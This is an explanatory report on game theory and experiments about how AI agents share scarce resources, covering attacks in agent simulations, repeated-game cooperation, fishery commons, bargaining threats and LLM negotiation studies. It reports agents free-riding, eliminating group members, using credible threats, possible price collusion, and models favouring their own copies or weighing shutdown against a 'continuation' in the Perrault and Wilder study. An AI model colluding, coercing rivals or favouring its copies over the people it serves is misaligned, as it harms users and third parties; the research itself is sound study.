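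At 2 units of food per turn, the lowest setting, two runs produced 76 and 85 attacks, and only 3 or 4 of the 16 agents survived all 60 turns. At 7 units, there were 19 attacks, and only one agent was alive after 20 turns. Much of the drop in attacks came from agents starving before they could fight. Attacks made up roughly one action in eight at the lowest setting and one in eleven at the highest, so scarcity had little effect on how readily living agents attacked. Trade peaked at 29 exchanges at 5 units, compared with 11 or 12 at 2 units and 8 at 7. Pasichnyk concludes that moderate pressure is best for cooperation, but the peak in trade comes from one run.

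In another run, where the agents competed to reproduce and food was easy to get, no agent attacked another in 40 turns. Each agent needed a partner to reproduce, so it depended on the others. But the agents could also send messages, and they lived on a smaller grid. With a single run and this many differences, it's impossible to say why there were no attacks.

The models in both studies are old by late 2026, so the attack rates are weak evidence of what current agents would do. The newest model in the Sugarscape-style study dates from May 2025, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is older.

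The number of attacks can also be a misleading guide to how often agents eliminate each other. In the game in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026), an agent with more military power than its neighbour always wins a fight and takes some of the neighbour's industry. An agent that can see its neighbours' strength therefore knows in advance whether it would win. Agents given this kind of information attacked more, but more of them coexisted. Because a raid may leave its victim in the game, agents can attack often but rarely eliminate each other. The agents also had false information about whether their shared resource could regrow, which may have affected how they treated each other.

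In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Five agents shared a fishery and could vote to pass a law removing one of the group. Each agent needed 7 units of fish per round, and in the harshest version the sustainable catch fell to 28 units, enough for only four agents. The agents often proposed removal laws but almost always voted them down. Across all three levels of scarcity, only 1.6% passed when a preview named the agent who would be removed.

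In the harshest version, only 1 of 40 runs lasted all 12 rounds without an agent starving. When Rehm let the models reason at length, 11 of 40 runs did, and in all 11 the agents had removed at least one member. More reasoning made these agents more willing to eliminate a member when that would keep the others from starving.

Votes also depended heavily on how Rehm presented the choice. The same removal law won 8% of votes when the preview named its victim and 55% when the removal would happen only in a later crisis. One sentence of framing could raise agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. Because these effects are so large, a model's removal rate in one version of a game is a poor guide to its behavior in another.

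Rehm also gave the group a reserve of 100 units, which the agents could hand out by passing a law. Proposals to remove members almost disappeared. As before, 11 of the 40 runs lasted to the end without starvation, and all five agents remained in 10 of those. In the other 29 runs, at least one agent starved or the fishery collapsed.

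## How can agents that tolerate each other avoid ruining what they share?

Agents that leave each other alone can still use up what they all depend on, as often happened in Rehm's fishery. If no agent can eliminate another, a self-interested agent's main reason to hold back is what the others might do to it later.

### The threat of retaliation

In the request-limit game, each agent gets 3 if both keep to their halves, which game theorists call the reward (R), and 1 if both flood, which they call the punishment (P). If only one agent floods, it gets 5, the temptation (T), and the agent that holds back gets 0, the sucker's payoff (S).

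The harshest answer to defection is a strategy called grim trigger. An agent that uses it cooperates until the other defects once, then defects forever. Against such an agent, cooperating is worth R every hour, or R/(1 − δ) in total. Defecting brings T once and P in every later hour. Cooperating is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With these payoffs, the threshold for δ is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. At δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 jobs and defecting 14. At δ = 0.3, cooperating is worth about 4.3 jobs and defecting about 5.4, so the threat does not deter defection.

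The threat is believable because once both agents flood, neither gains by stopping alone. But it works only if the agents don't know which hour will be their last. If they do know, neither can be punished later for flooding in that hour, so both flood. Since they will flood in the last hour whatever happens before it, they have no reason to hold back in the second-to-last hour either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier hour. Agents that share a deadline could face this problem.

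Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models respond to how long a match is likely to last. They ran tournaments with the same four payoffs and told the models the chance that a match would end after each round. Chances of 10%, 25% and 75% give δ values of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25, so cooperation can be stable in the first two cases but not in the third.

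| Chance of ending after each round | δ | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o-mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2% | 96% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved roughly as the theory predicts, but GPT-4o-mini cooperated most when cooperation made least sense. Each tournament began with two copies each of ten programmed strategies and two models, and those that scored well gained places over five phases. In the 75% tournament, Gemini ended with 16 of the 24 places, while GPT-4o-mini had lost both of its places by the third phase. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once and used small models, so the table is better evidence that models differ than of how any current model would play.

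### Why patience permits bad outcomes too

A high δ makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two agents that both flood every hour are also in equilibrium, however patient they are.

The general result is the folk theorem. If the players are patient enough, any average payoffs they could jointly produce can result from an equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than it could guarantee itself against the worst the others can do. In the request-limit game, each agent can guarantee itself 1 job an hour by flooding, so the theorem covers a wide range of arrangements that give each agent more than that.

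Some of these arrangements are very unfair. Suppose A alternates hourly between keeping to its half and flooding, while B always keeps to its half. A averages 4 jobs an hour and B averages 1.5. If B ever floods, A floods forever after, which leaves B with 1 job an hour. When δ is above about 0.85, B does better by accepting this than by flooding. So an operator who sees two agents work side by side for weeks without a dispute can't conclude that the arrangement is fair, or even efficient. The same kind of threat can sustain price collusion, in which agents keep prices high at their customers' expense.

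Better monitoring or a longer future together makes more arrangements stable, but which one the agents settle into depends on what each expects of the other, and often on bargaining.

### Tit-for-tat and honest mistakes

Grim trigger ends cooperation permanently after one defection, even an accidental one. A milder rule, tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It punishes a defector immediately but cooperates again once the defector does. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and tit-for-tat beat far more elaborate rules.

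Tit-for-tat works badly when agents misread each other's moves. Suppose A keeps to its half, but the service is slow and B concludes that A flooded. B floods in the next hour. A copies that an hour later, when B has gone back to cooperating, and the two keep taking turns flooding. Each averages 2.5 jobs an hour instead of 3. A second misreading may restore cooperation or push both into constant flooding. If errors keep occurring, two tit-for-tat agents spend equal time in all four combinations of moves in the long run and average 2.25 jobs an hour, however rare the errors are.

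Agents on a shared network can misjudge what is interfering with their work, as they did in both of Anthropic's turf wars. An agent that retaliates against the wrong cause can start a feud nobody wanted.

A generous version of tit-for-tat lets some defections pass. The one in the tournaments of Payne and Alloui-Cros forgives 10% of them, so a feud started by one mistake lasts ten rounds on average. But a rival can exploit an agent that forgives too often. Flooding once gains the rival 2 extra jobs, and an hour of punishment loses it 3, because it finishes none while it cooperates and the generous agent floods. If the generous agent punishes fewer than two thirds of floods, a patient rival gains by flooding occasionally.

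Another repair is "win-stay, lose-shift", in which an agent repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3 and switches after earning 1 or 0. If one of two such agents floods by mistake, it earns 5 and floods again, while the other earns 0 and switches to flooding. Both then earn 1 and switch back to cooperating. But against a rival that always floods, the agent cooperates every second hour and earns 0 each time it does.

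Win-stay, lose-shift grew from two places to six in the first of the 2025 tournaments, which used older models and a 10% chance of ending. Grim trigger grew to five, and tit-for-tat stayed at two. How well a rule does depends on the other players, so Axelrod's result isn't a reason to build tit-for-tat into every agent.

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 behaved much like grim trigger. The models knew that each game lasted ten rounds. In each round, a player scored 8 points if both cooperated, 5 if both defected, 10 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. Two copies of GPT-4 cooperated throughout and scored 80 points each. Against a program that defected only in the first round, GPT-4 cooperated once and then defected nine times, scoring 90 points to the program's 10.

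That unforgiving play earned GPT-4 more than the 72 points it would have got by forgiving the program at once, because the program never retaliated. Refusing to forgive would be a much worse policy towards an agent that could retaliate and had flooded by accident.

GPT-4's behavior also depended heavily on what it knew about its opponent. When Akata and colleagues told it that the other player could make mistakes, it had an excuse for a defection and began to cooperate again afterward. When they told it that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, and so would never punish it, it defected in every round.

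### Crowds, hidden actions and new names

When only two agents use a service, each knows who caused the trouble, but on a busy network an agent may see only that the service is slow. Suppose the others trace a flood to its source with probability q each hour, and the flooder carries on until they do. The lowest δ at which an agent holds back then rises from 0.5 to 1/(1 + q). That is 0.8 if the hourly chance of being traced is one in four, and about 0.91 if it is one in ten.

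Even when the agents know which of them flooded the network, they may only be able to retaliate by flooding it too. That also hurts every agent that kept to its share, so they may prefer to let the offence pass. A penalty that falls only on the offender avoids this problem. Rehm's agents, for instance, could write fines for excessive catches into their laws. But enforcement takes effort, and each agent would rather leave it to the others. An agent that punishes may also put itself at risk if the offender can eliminate it.

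An agent that can easily change its name escapes punishment. It floods, drops its distrusted name, and returns as a stranger. If the others trust strangers, it collects 5 jobs every hour while honest agents collect 3. The others could shut out each new name for an hour. An agent that kept flooding and changing names would then average 2.5 jobs an hour, and would do better to behave if its δ were above about 0.67. But honest newcomers would have to wait too. One with four hours of work to do would spend a fifth of its time waiting, and most strangers are probably honest on a network where users constantly start new agents.

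Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested language models under some of these conditions. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool. The game then multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally. With all seven in one group, an agent gets back only 0.23 tokens for each token it contributes. Each agent therefore does best in any single round by keeping everything, but if everyone gives everything, each ends up with 12 more tokens than if nobody gives.

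In each round, agents could join a group whose members could reward or punish one another. Each token an agent spent on punishment took 3 tokens from its target. The researchers reshuffled the agents' names every round, so an agent could punish another for behavior it had just seen but couldn't identify the same offender in later rounds.

Llama-3.3-70B gave 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average, about the same as the 18.3 that people gave in an earlier experiment with a similar design. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gave about 14. The models trained to reason at length before answering gave less. o1-mini gave 5.4 on average, and 69% of its contributions were 5 tokens or fewer. In one round, its stated reason for giving nothing was that this "allows me to maximize my own payoff".

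Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning can undermine cooperation, but their results support a weaker claim. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, and two of the five configurations had only one run. For o3-mini, average contributions rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 tokens at the low setting to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, though nearly 30% of contributions at the high setting were 5 tokens or fewer. Models that reason longer may be more likely to identify that free-riding earns more, but they don't always free-ride as a result.

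To enforce cooperation, the human players punished more often than they rewarded, by 1.66 to 1, while every model rewarded more than it punished. Rewards are pleasant in a group that already cooperates, and unlike punishments, they don't destroy tokens. But an agent that gives nothing still keeps its full 20 tokens plus its share of the pool, so it's unclear whether a group that relies mainly on rewards could hold off a determined free-rider.

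More recent evidence on being watched comes from Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*. They put current models in a simulation where each had to earn credits to pay for its upkeep and chose between packages of work that paid different amounts to itself and to another model. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 became more generous when they learned that future partners would see a record of their choices. Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to nearly everyone from the start and hardly changed.

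This suggests that hidden actions would weaken cooperation more among agents like Sol or GLM than among agents like Fable. But generosity that doesn't depend on being seen can be exploited, because a partner that expects it regardless has little to lose by taking advantage. Perrault and Wilder warn that small changes in framing can dramatically change what these models do, so the results may not carry over to a real network.

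### When the resource has to regrow

A per-minute request limit refills no matter how badly the agents behaved in the previous minute, but other resources recover only if their users leave enough behind. An account's standing with an outside service can work this way if the provider cuts the allowance of accounts that overload it.

Researchers usually study this problem with a fishery. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation built for language models, in which five agents fish a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. At the end of each month the remaining fish double, up to that limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. The group can catch up to half the stock at the start of each month without shrinking it. For a full lake that is 50 tons, or 10 per agent.

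Small excesses add up quickly. Suppose four agents each take 10 tons a month and the fifth takes 15, for a total of 55. The stock falls from 100 tons to 90 after one month, 70 after two and 30 after three, and runs out in the fourth.

Regrowth alone gives a single agent too little reason to hold back. A ton of fish left in the lake becomes two tons next month. A sole owner would get both tons, but if the five agents divide the fish equally, the one that left the ton gets only 0.4 of a ton back. Restraint therefore still depends on how the others will respond. If they respond to overfishing by overfishing too, they can permanently wipe out the fish they all depend on.

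Restraint is harder to sustain in larger groups. With n agents, each can take 50/n tons a month for as long as all of them hold back. An agent that grabs everything the others leave takes 50 + 50/n tons once and ends the fishery. Holding back is better only if δ is at least n/(n + 1), which is 0.67 for two agents, 0.83 for five and 0.98 for fifty.

Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models on the lake and on two equivalent problems, a pasture and a polluted river. All five agents in a run used the same model. They chose their catches privately, then saw what everyone had taken and could discuss it. A run counted as a survival if the resource lasted 12 months.

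| Model | Runs in which the resource lasted 12 months |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40% |
| Qwen-110B | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 7% |
| Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-3.5 and other weaker models | 0% |

Several of the weaker models emptied the resource in the first month. Piatti and colleagues attribute this more to poor foresight than to greed. When asked to choose a catch alone, the models picked a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. Groups lasted longer when their model was better at working out the safe limit from its beliefs about the others. Groups that couldn't talk overused the resource by 22% more than groups that could.

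The researchers then added a line to each agent's memory stating what would happen if everyone took more than the safe amount, a form of reasoning called universalization. This lengthened survival by four months on average. But the line also included the safe limit, so the agents may have cooperated better because they considered everyone's behaviour, or only because they didn't have to calculate the limit themselves.

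Foresight doesn't protect a group from a selfish member. When Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer told to maximize its own profit and ignore the others' welfare, the survival rate with GPT-4o fell from 53% (eight of fifteen runs) to 33% (five of fifteen). That difference could be chance, but the average catch per agent also fell by nearly half. In one run, the original four agents persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

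An agent can also improve how others in its group behave. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated part of the work and then mixed two models in one fishery, DeepSeek-V3 and the weaker GPT-4o-mini. They report that the stronger model can lead the weaker one to show similar restraint. This finding is more relevant to a network with agents from many developers than results from five copies of one model.

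These poor scores are weak evidence about today's best models, which are far better at arithmetic than GPT-4o. Later commons experiments have often used older models too. For example, *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) ran GovSim with GPT-4.1, Llama-3.3-70B and two other models. Rehm's agents were newer and still lost members or the fishery in most runs, but they had to eat a fixed amount every round, which made the task harder.

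*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out that GovSim also gives every agent the same right to fish. On a real network, one agent may have administrator rights that the others lack, and the others' threats are then less effective.

If foresight was the main obstacle, stronger models should do better in commons games. The free-riding of o1-mini is consistent with this. In the fishery, five agents that hold back for a year take 120 tons each, while one that grabs everything in the first month gets 60, so a patient, selfish agent that calculates well has a reason to hold back. In the public goods game, the same agent would see that giving costs it money in every round, and that only the others' reactions can make up for the loss.

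### Agents that think alike

Many agents on a network may be copies of one model. If an agent expects another to make the same choice as itself with probability s, then cooperating in the request-limit game yields 3s on average and flooding yields s + 5(1 − s). Cooperating is better when s exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. For two exact copies in the same situation, s would be well above that threshold, even if they met only once.

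Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should reason like this. On the causal view, flooding is still better whatever the other copy does, because one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's. On the evidential view, an agent should treat its own choice as evidence of what its copy will do. Agents that can read each other's code might not have to guess how similar they are.

Similarity did not help the agents cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma that Anthropic ran. Although they could talk to one another, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. They behaved like copies of one another but apparently didn't take into account that they were copies. Anthropic doesn't report which model it used or how often this happened.

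Anthropic's flooded job queue failed in a similar way. Asking for a slot 30 times a second helps an agent if the others ask once a minute, but not if they all do it. At that rate, ten agents would take just over two hours to send the 2.4 million requests the system received. According to Anthropic, agents with the same model and similar instructions make the same decision at the same moment, so a bad choice that would be an isolated problem among different people becomes a failure of the whole system.

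Similarity helps when every agent should do the same thing, such as keep to its share or join a common test system, but it hurts when they should do different things. Even polite copies could jam a queue if each waited exactly one minute after a refusal and then asked again. Similarity also removes the chance that different errors cancel out. If five copies each overestimate their share of the lake by one ton, they take 55 tons between them, which empties it as fast as if one agent took 15 tons and the other four took 10 each.

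Anthropic suggests a forum where agents can agree on common rules, but says the result depends on their instructions and the model's willingness to collaborate. A forum could let identical agents agree to act at different times, which is hard to arrange without communicating. But the agents in the prisoner's dilemma still defected together even though they could communicate.

Perrault and Wilder found that current models treat similarity in different ways. GPT-5.6 Sol valued another model's credits as highly as its own when the prompt described that model as its "continuation", as a "fork" of itself, or as having similar goals. It would often accept shutdown to give 10,000 credits to a continuation, but almost never to a fork. The two descriptions differed only in that word, so its concern for copies depended partly on what the researchers called them.

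In another condition, the researchers told the models that they would run the test many times and score each model on its average credits. Under that rule, cooperation between copies of a model would raise its score. Claude Fable 5.1 began to favour its own copies over other models, but GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 mostly became less generous and took more credits for themselves.

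## How do agents divide a resource that each wants more of?

Patient agents can sustain many different divisions of a shared resource, including very unfair ones, so they still have to settle on one. Bargaining theory tries to predict which division two agents will reach when each wants more and both lose if they can't agree.

### Nash's solution

Suppose agents A and B can share 100 units of request capacity an hour. If they can't agree on a split, their requests collide, and A gets only 20 units and B gets 40. These payoffs are called the disagreement point. An agreement makes the other 40 units usable, and the agents have to decide how to divide them.

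The standard answer comes from *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), which lists conditions that a settlement between two rational parties should meet instead of modeling their offers. No other available deal may be better for both. Parties in identical positions must get the same payoff. Removing deals that the parties would not have chosen must not change their choice. The choice also must not depend on the units in which each party counts its payoff.

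The only rule that meets all these conditions is to pick the deal with the largest product of the two agents' gains over the disagreement point. In the example, the gains add up to 40, so the product is largest when each agent gains 20 (20 × 20 = 400), and the agents settle on 40 units for A and 60 for B. An even split would give gains of 30 and 10, with a product of 300.

The proof starts by rescaling the payoffs so that the deal with the largest product of gains gives each agent a gain of 1. No available deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because a lottery between such a deal and the (1, 1) deal could have a product above 1, the maximum. If every pair of gains adding up to 2 or less were available, the options would treat the agents alike, so (1, 1) would be the only choice that is both equal and efficient. Removing the imaginary deals leaves (1, 1) available, so the agents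 still choose it.

The lotteries also help when agents can't split what they want. If one agent must write a program in Rust and the other must write the same program in TypeScript, they can't compromise on a language, but they can agree to pick one at random, and the loser then has to honour the result. If each values its own language at 100 and the other's at 0, and failing to agree again gives A 20 and B 40, Nash's rule gives A a 40% chance of winning the draw.

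The importance of an agent's work doesn't by itself affect the split, because the units used to measure value don't matter. If every unit of capacity were worth ten times as much to A's user, A would still get 40. Urgent work gets an agent a larger share only if it changes what happens if the agents fail to agree.

### Threats

Each agent gets its fallback plus half of the surplus, so A's share is (100 + A's fallback − B's fallback)/2. An agent can therefore increase its share by raising its fallback. If A sets up its own slow service that raises its fallback from 20 to 30, its share rises from 40 to 45, even if it never uses the service.

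An agent can also gain by lowering its rival's fallback. Suppose B can credibly threaten to block A completely if the talks fail, although doing so would lose B 5 units. The disagreement point becomes 0 for A and 35 for B, the surplus becomes 65, and the split becomes 32.5 for A and 67.5 for B. B gains 7.5 units without carrying out the threat. By the same formula, any credible threat benefits the agent that makes it if carrying it out would hurt the rival more than that agent.

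Nash's first paper excluded such cases by assuming that neither party can affect the other without its consent. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to threats. Other theorists later proposed different solutions. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, point out that the major ones give the same result when two fully informed parties can freely transfer payoff to each other, as A and B can with request capacity.

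B's threat to block A helps B only if A believes it. Once the talks have failed, blocking A would leave B with 35 units instead of 40, so B would rather not do it. If A knows this, it can ignore the threat and hold out for 40. B therefore needs a way to commit itself in advance, such as a program that blocks A at noon unless the two have signed a deal.

The power to eliminate a rival affects deals even when nobody uses it. If B could be sure of locking A out and keeping the whole service, again losing 5 units in the process, the disagreement point would be 0 for A and 95 for B. A would settle for 2.5 units. It would still be running and have access, but it would get almost nothing done.

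A's fallback also differs from what A would have had if B had never existed. Suppose the 100-unit plan exists only because both users pay for it, and A's user alone would have bought a 35-unit plan. A gets 40 units without the threat, which is more than it would have had alone, but only 32.5 with it. The agents don't fight or waste capacity, and both prefer the deal to no deal, yet A is worse off than if B had never existed. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) bases a model of very unequal partners on this distinction.

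### Speed and patience

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) models the talks themselves, including who speaks first and how long they last, neither of which affects Nash's rule. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie, and they get nothing until one accepts the other's offer. Delay makes the pie worth less to both.

Suppose both have the same discount factor δ from one offer to the next, and call the proposer's share x. A player that refuses an offer becomes the proposer in the next round and gets x then, which is worth δx now. The current proposer therefore has to offer δx and no more, and keeps 1 − δx. Setting this equal to x gives

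x = 1/(1 + δ)

With a discount factor of δ = 0.5, the first proposer gets 66.7% of the resource, and with δ = 0.9 it gets 52.6%. The other player accepts at once because it would gain nothing by waiting.

Software agents can exchange offers within seconds, so δ from one offer to the next is very close to 1, and proposing first brings almost no advantage. If a unit of capacity loses a tenth of its value in an hour and the agents make an offer every six seconds, the first proposer gets about 50.004%.

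Faster offers don't remove the advantage of being more patient. If A values capacity an hour from now at 0.9 of its present value and B values it at 0.5, A gets about 87% however quickly the offers follow each other. An agent whose task is due soon is in a weak position against one that has all week, at least if the other agent knows about the deadline.

Response time also affects the split. Suppose both agents are equally patient, but A needs two seconds to make a counteroffer and B needs eight. A's refusals then cause a quarter as much delay as B's, and in the model A gets about 80% of the resource. There is some reason to doubt this result, and a slow agent that insisted on half might well get it. A few seconds of delay matter very little here, and the prediction holds only if both agents reason through the whole chain of possible offers and expect each other to do the same.

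Rubinstein also considers players that lose a fixed amount each round. If the player that loses less per round proposes first, it gets the entire resource. Agents face a similar loss because each message uses computing time, so in theory an agent running on a cheap model could force concessions from one running on an expensive model.

### Two ideas of a fair split

Agents can also fail to agree because they apply different standards. In the original example, with fallbacks of 20 and 40 and no threats, Nash's rule still gives 40 and 60 if A has no use for more than 50 units, because A was not going to get more than 50 anyway.

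*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) replaces one of Nash's four axioms, the condition about unavailable deals. The new axiom requires, roughly, that an agent never ends up with less because its own possibilities have improved. This leads to a different solution, which gives each agent the same fraction of the largest gain it could get. A could gain at most 30 units and B at most 40. Each gets four sevenths of its maximum gain, so A ends with about 37.1 units and B with about 62.9.

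Both standards are defensible. A can say that its limit of 50 was never relevant, and B can say that an agent with less to gain should get less. But if A demands 40 and B demands 62.9, their demands total 102.9 units, and only 100 are available. If neither gives way, they fall back to 20 and 40, losing 40 units between them because they couldn't agree on 2.9.

Simply giving in also has a drawback, because it rewards agents for adopting whichever standard suits them. The Rust agent in Anthropic's server experiment did something similar when it called for a measure on which it expected to win.

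In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests that an agent should accept less than it considers fair only if the other side also gets less than the agent considers that side's fair share. A would then accept 37 units if B took no more than, say, 59. B could accept those numbers by its own standard too. The agents would leave 4 units unused instead of losing 40. B would gain nothing by insisting on its standard, since it could have had 60 by accepting A's.

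A commenter on the post proposed a less wasteful version in which each agent gets what the other considers its fair share, which would be 37.1 for A and 60 for B. Another commenter objected that an agent's claim would then affect only the other agent's payoff, so it could make extreme claims without lowering its own payoff.

Yudkowsky's version also has a weakness, because both agents would want to share the 4 idle units once the deal is done. If B expects that to happen, it no longer faces a penalty for insisting on its own standard. To keep the penalty, the agents would have to commit to leaving those units idle.

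### Trading across several resources

When two agents divide all of a single resource, each unit one gains is a unit the other loses. With two resources, both can gain if they value the resources differently. Suppose A and B share 100 units of request capacity and 100 units of processor time. A mostly calls outside services, so a unit of requests is worth 3 to it and a unit of processor time is worth 1. B runs long computations and has the opposite values. Splitting both resources evenly gives each agent a total value of 200, but each gets 300 if A takes all the requests and B takes all the processor time.

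In Nash's example, two people, Bill and Jack, own nine small goods between them and have no money. Under his rule, Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. By their own valuations, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. If those valuations were in dollars and the two could pay each other, Bill would keep the ball, which he values more than Jack does. The total gain would rise from 17 to 18, and each would gain 9 after payment. A common currency, such as transferable credits, could likewise help agents, because they would no longer need to find goods that balance.

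To find these trades, agents have to learn what the others want, but revealing their own preferences is risky. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who would trade ten oranges for one apple but pretends to care less in order to give only five. If A and B both hid their preferences well, they might split everything evenly and lose 100 each.

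### How current models bargain

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is the most realistic test so far of whether language models bargain as these theories predict. It was a week-long market for the personal belongings of 69 employees, each with a budget of $100. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to sell or buy and at what price, and the answers became instructions for that person's agent. The agents then posted items, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack, with no human involved until people met to hand over the goods.

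Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets led to real exchanges, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

Opus, the stronger model, got better terms than Haiku. In the mixed markets, people represented by Opus completed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. All three differences are statistically significant. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

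People whose agents got them worse deals mostly didn't notice. On a scale where 4 meant that a deal was fair to both sides, people rated Opus deals at 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect. Sellers who gave that instruction got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that gap came from their higher asking prices.

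Anthropic calls this a pilot with a self-selected group, and the market wasn't designed to be especially competitive. An agent that failed to reach a deal kept its item or its money, so the results are weak evidence about bargaining under threat. The pilot also compared two models from the same developer.

A much larger study suggests that the advantage of stronger models doesn't reliably carry over to negotiations between models from different companies. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller took turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, for up to ten rounds. Only the buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low. Within one model family, the stronger model did better. The buyer got 35% of the joint profit when GPT-5.2 sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, and 52% when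 they swapped roles. Liang and Xu describe Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as highly capable, but when the three companies' flagships bargained with each other, it kept only 27% of the joint profit as a seller, compared with 43% for GPT-5.2 and 48% for Gemini-3-Pro.

Liang and Xu also told both sides how patient each was. When the buyer was much more patient, theory predicted that it would get about 91% of the joint profit, but the AI buyers got 71%. When the seller was much more patient, theory predicted about 13% for the buyer, but the AI buyers got 40%. The more patient side got the larger share, as predicted, but the splits were closer to even than theory implied. Which side made the first offer had little effect.

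Users write their agents' instructions, so they can choose how patient an agent acts, regardless of what they would actually lose by waiting. Liang and Xu find that their main design explains only about 15% of the variation in buyers' shares, and that this patience setting accounts for 90% of the explained part. The other side in their study took the stated patience as fact, but agents would have little reason to believe such claims if every user could tell an agent to claim endless patience.

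In the main tests, where each model bargained with a copy of itself, the models reached a deal 98.9% of the time but took about three rounds, when in theory one or two should be enough. Two older models without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 36% and 20% of their negotiations, respectively. The flagship models never did so in these tests.

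Liang and Xu set the fallback at zero for both sides, so their study can't show whether models make use of a strong one. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) varied the bargainers' fallbacks and time pressure, and found that models largely ignored them. The models conceded more from the stronger position and less from the weaker one, the opposite of what the theory predicts. In a board game that Wyse and colleagues designed, models also did poorly when one player could reach its goal alone and the other needed help. Both studies used models such as GPT-4.1, which are well behind the best of late 2026, so newer models may make better use of a strong position.

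Models also seem to miss some of the gains from trading one term for another. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had agents negotiate a car sale with ten terms, including price, delivery date and warranty. Some agents received a ranked list of what the other side cared about. They described those priorities accurately in their reasoning but often gave the other side what it wanted without asking for enough in return. When only the seller had the list, the buyer ended up better off and the seller worse off than when neither had one.

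The final deals depended much more on the first price proposed than on what the agents valued. Cosentino and colleagues then required agents to name something to give and something to ask for before every offer. Individual offers looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient. Knowing what a rival wanted was not enough for these agents to find a good trade. The main experiments used one model, Qwen3-235B, with a repeat on DeepSeek-R1, so other models may not share this weakness.

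## Why would agents fight when a deal would leave both better off?

When agents fail to agree on a split, one of them may try to eliminate the other instead of keeping what it already had. Fighting takes effort and may damage what they both want, so some deal should leave both better off than a fight would. Fearon (1995) gave an influential formulation of the same puzzle for states at war in *Rationalist Explanations for War*.

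Suppose agents A and B both want a resource worth 100. If they fight, A wins it with probability p = 0.6, and each agent loses 10 whatever the outcome. Fighting is then worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B, so any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both. Changing p moves this range up or down, but the range exists as long as fighting causes some loss.

A could have gained more from a deal, so the gain it expected from attacking and the lack of anyone to stop it don't fully explain the attack. Fearon considers three obstacles to a deal: one side may have a reason to hide something it knows, one side may have a reason to break the deal later, or the stakes may be impossible to divide.

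### Hidden strength and bluffing

Talks can fail because both agents overestimate their chances of winning. If the prize is worth 100 and fighting costs each agent 10, then A holds out for 70 if it puts its chance of winning at 0.8, and B holds out for 50 if it puts its own at 0.6. Their demands add up to 120, which is more than the prize, so they fight. With these costs, no deal is possible once the two estimates add up to more than 1.2.

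Fearon doesn't think optimism about winning fully explains why agents fight. Their true chances of winning add up to 1, so if their estimates add up to more, both can tell that at least one of them is wrong, and they could find the mistake by comparing what they know. He argues that they don't because each wants a better deal.

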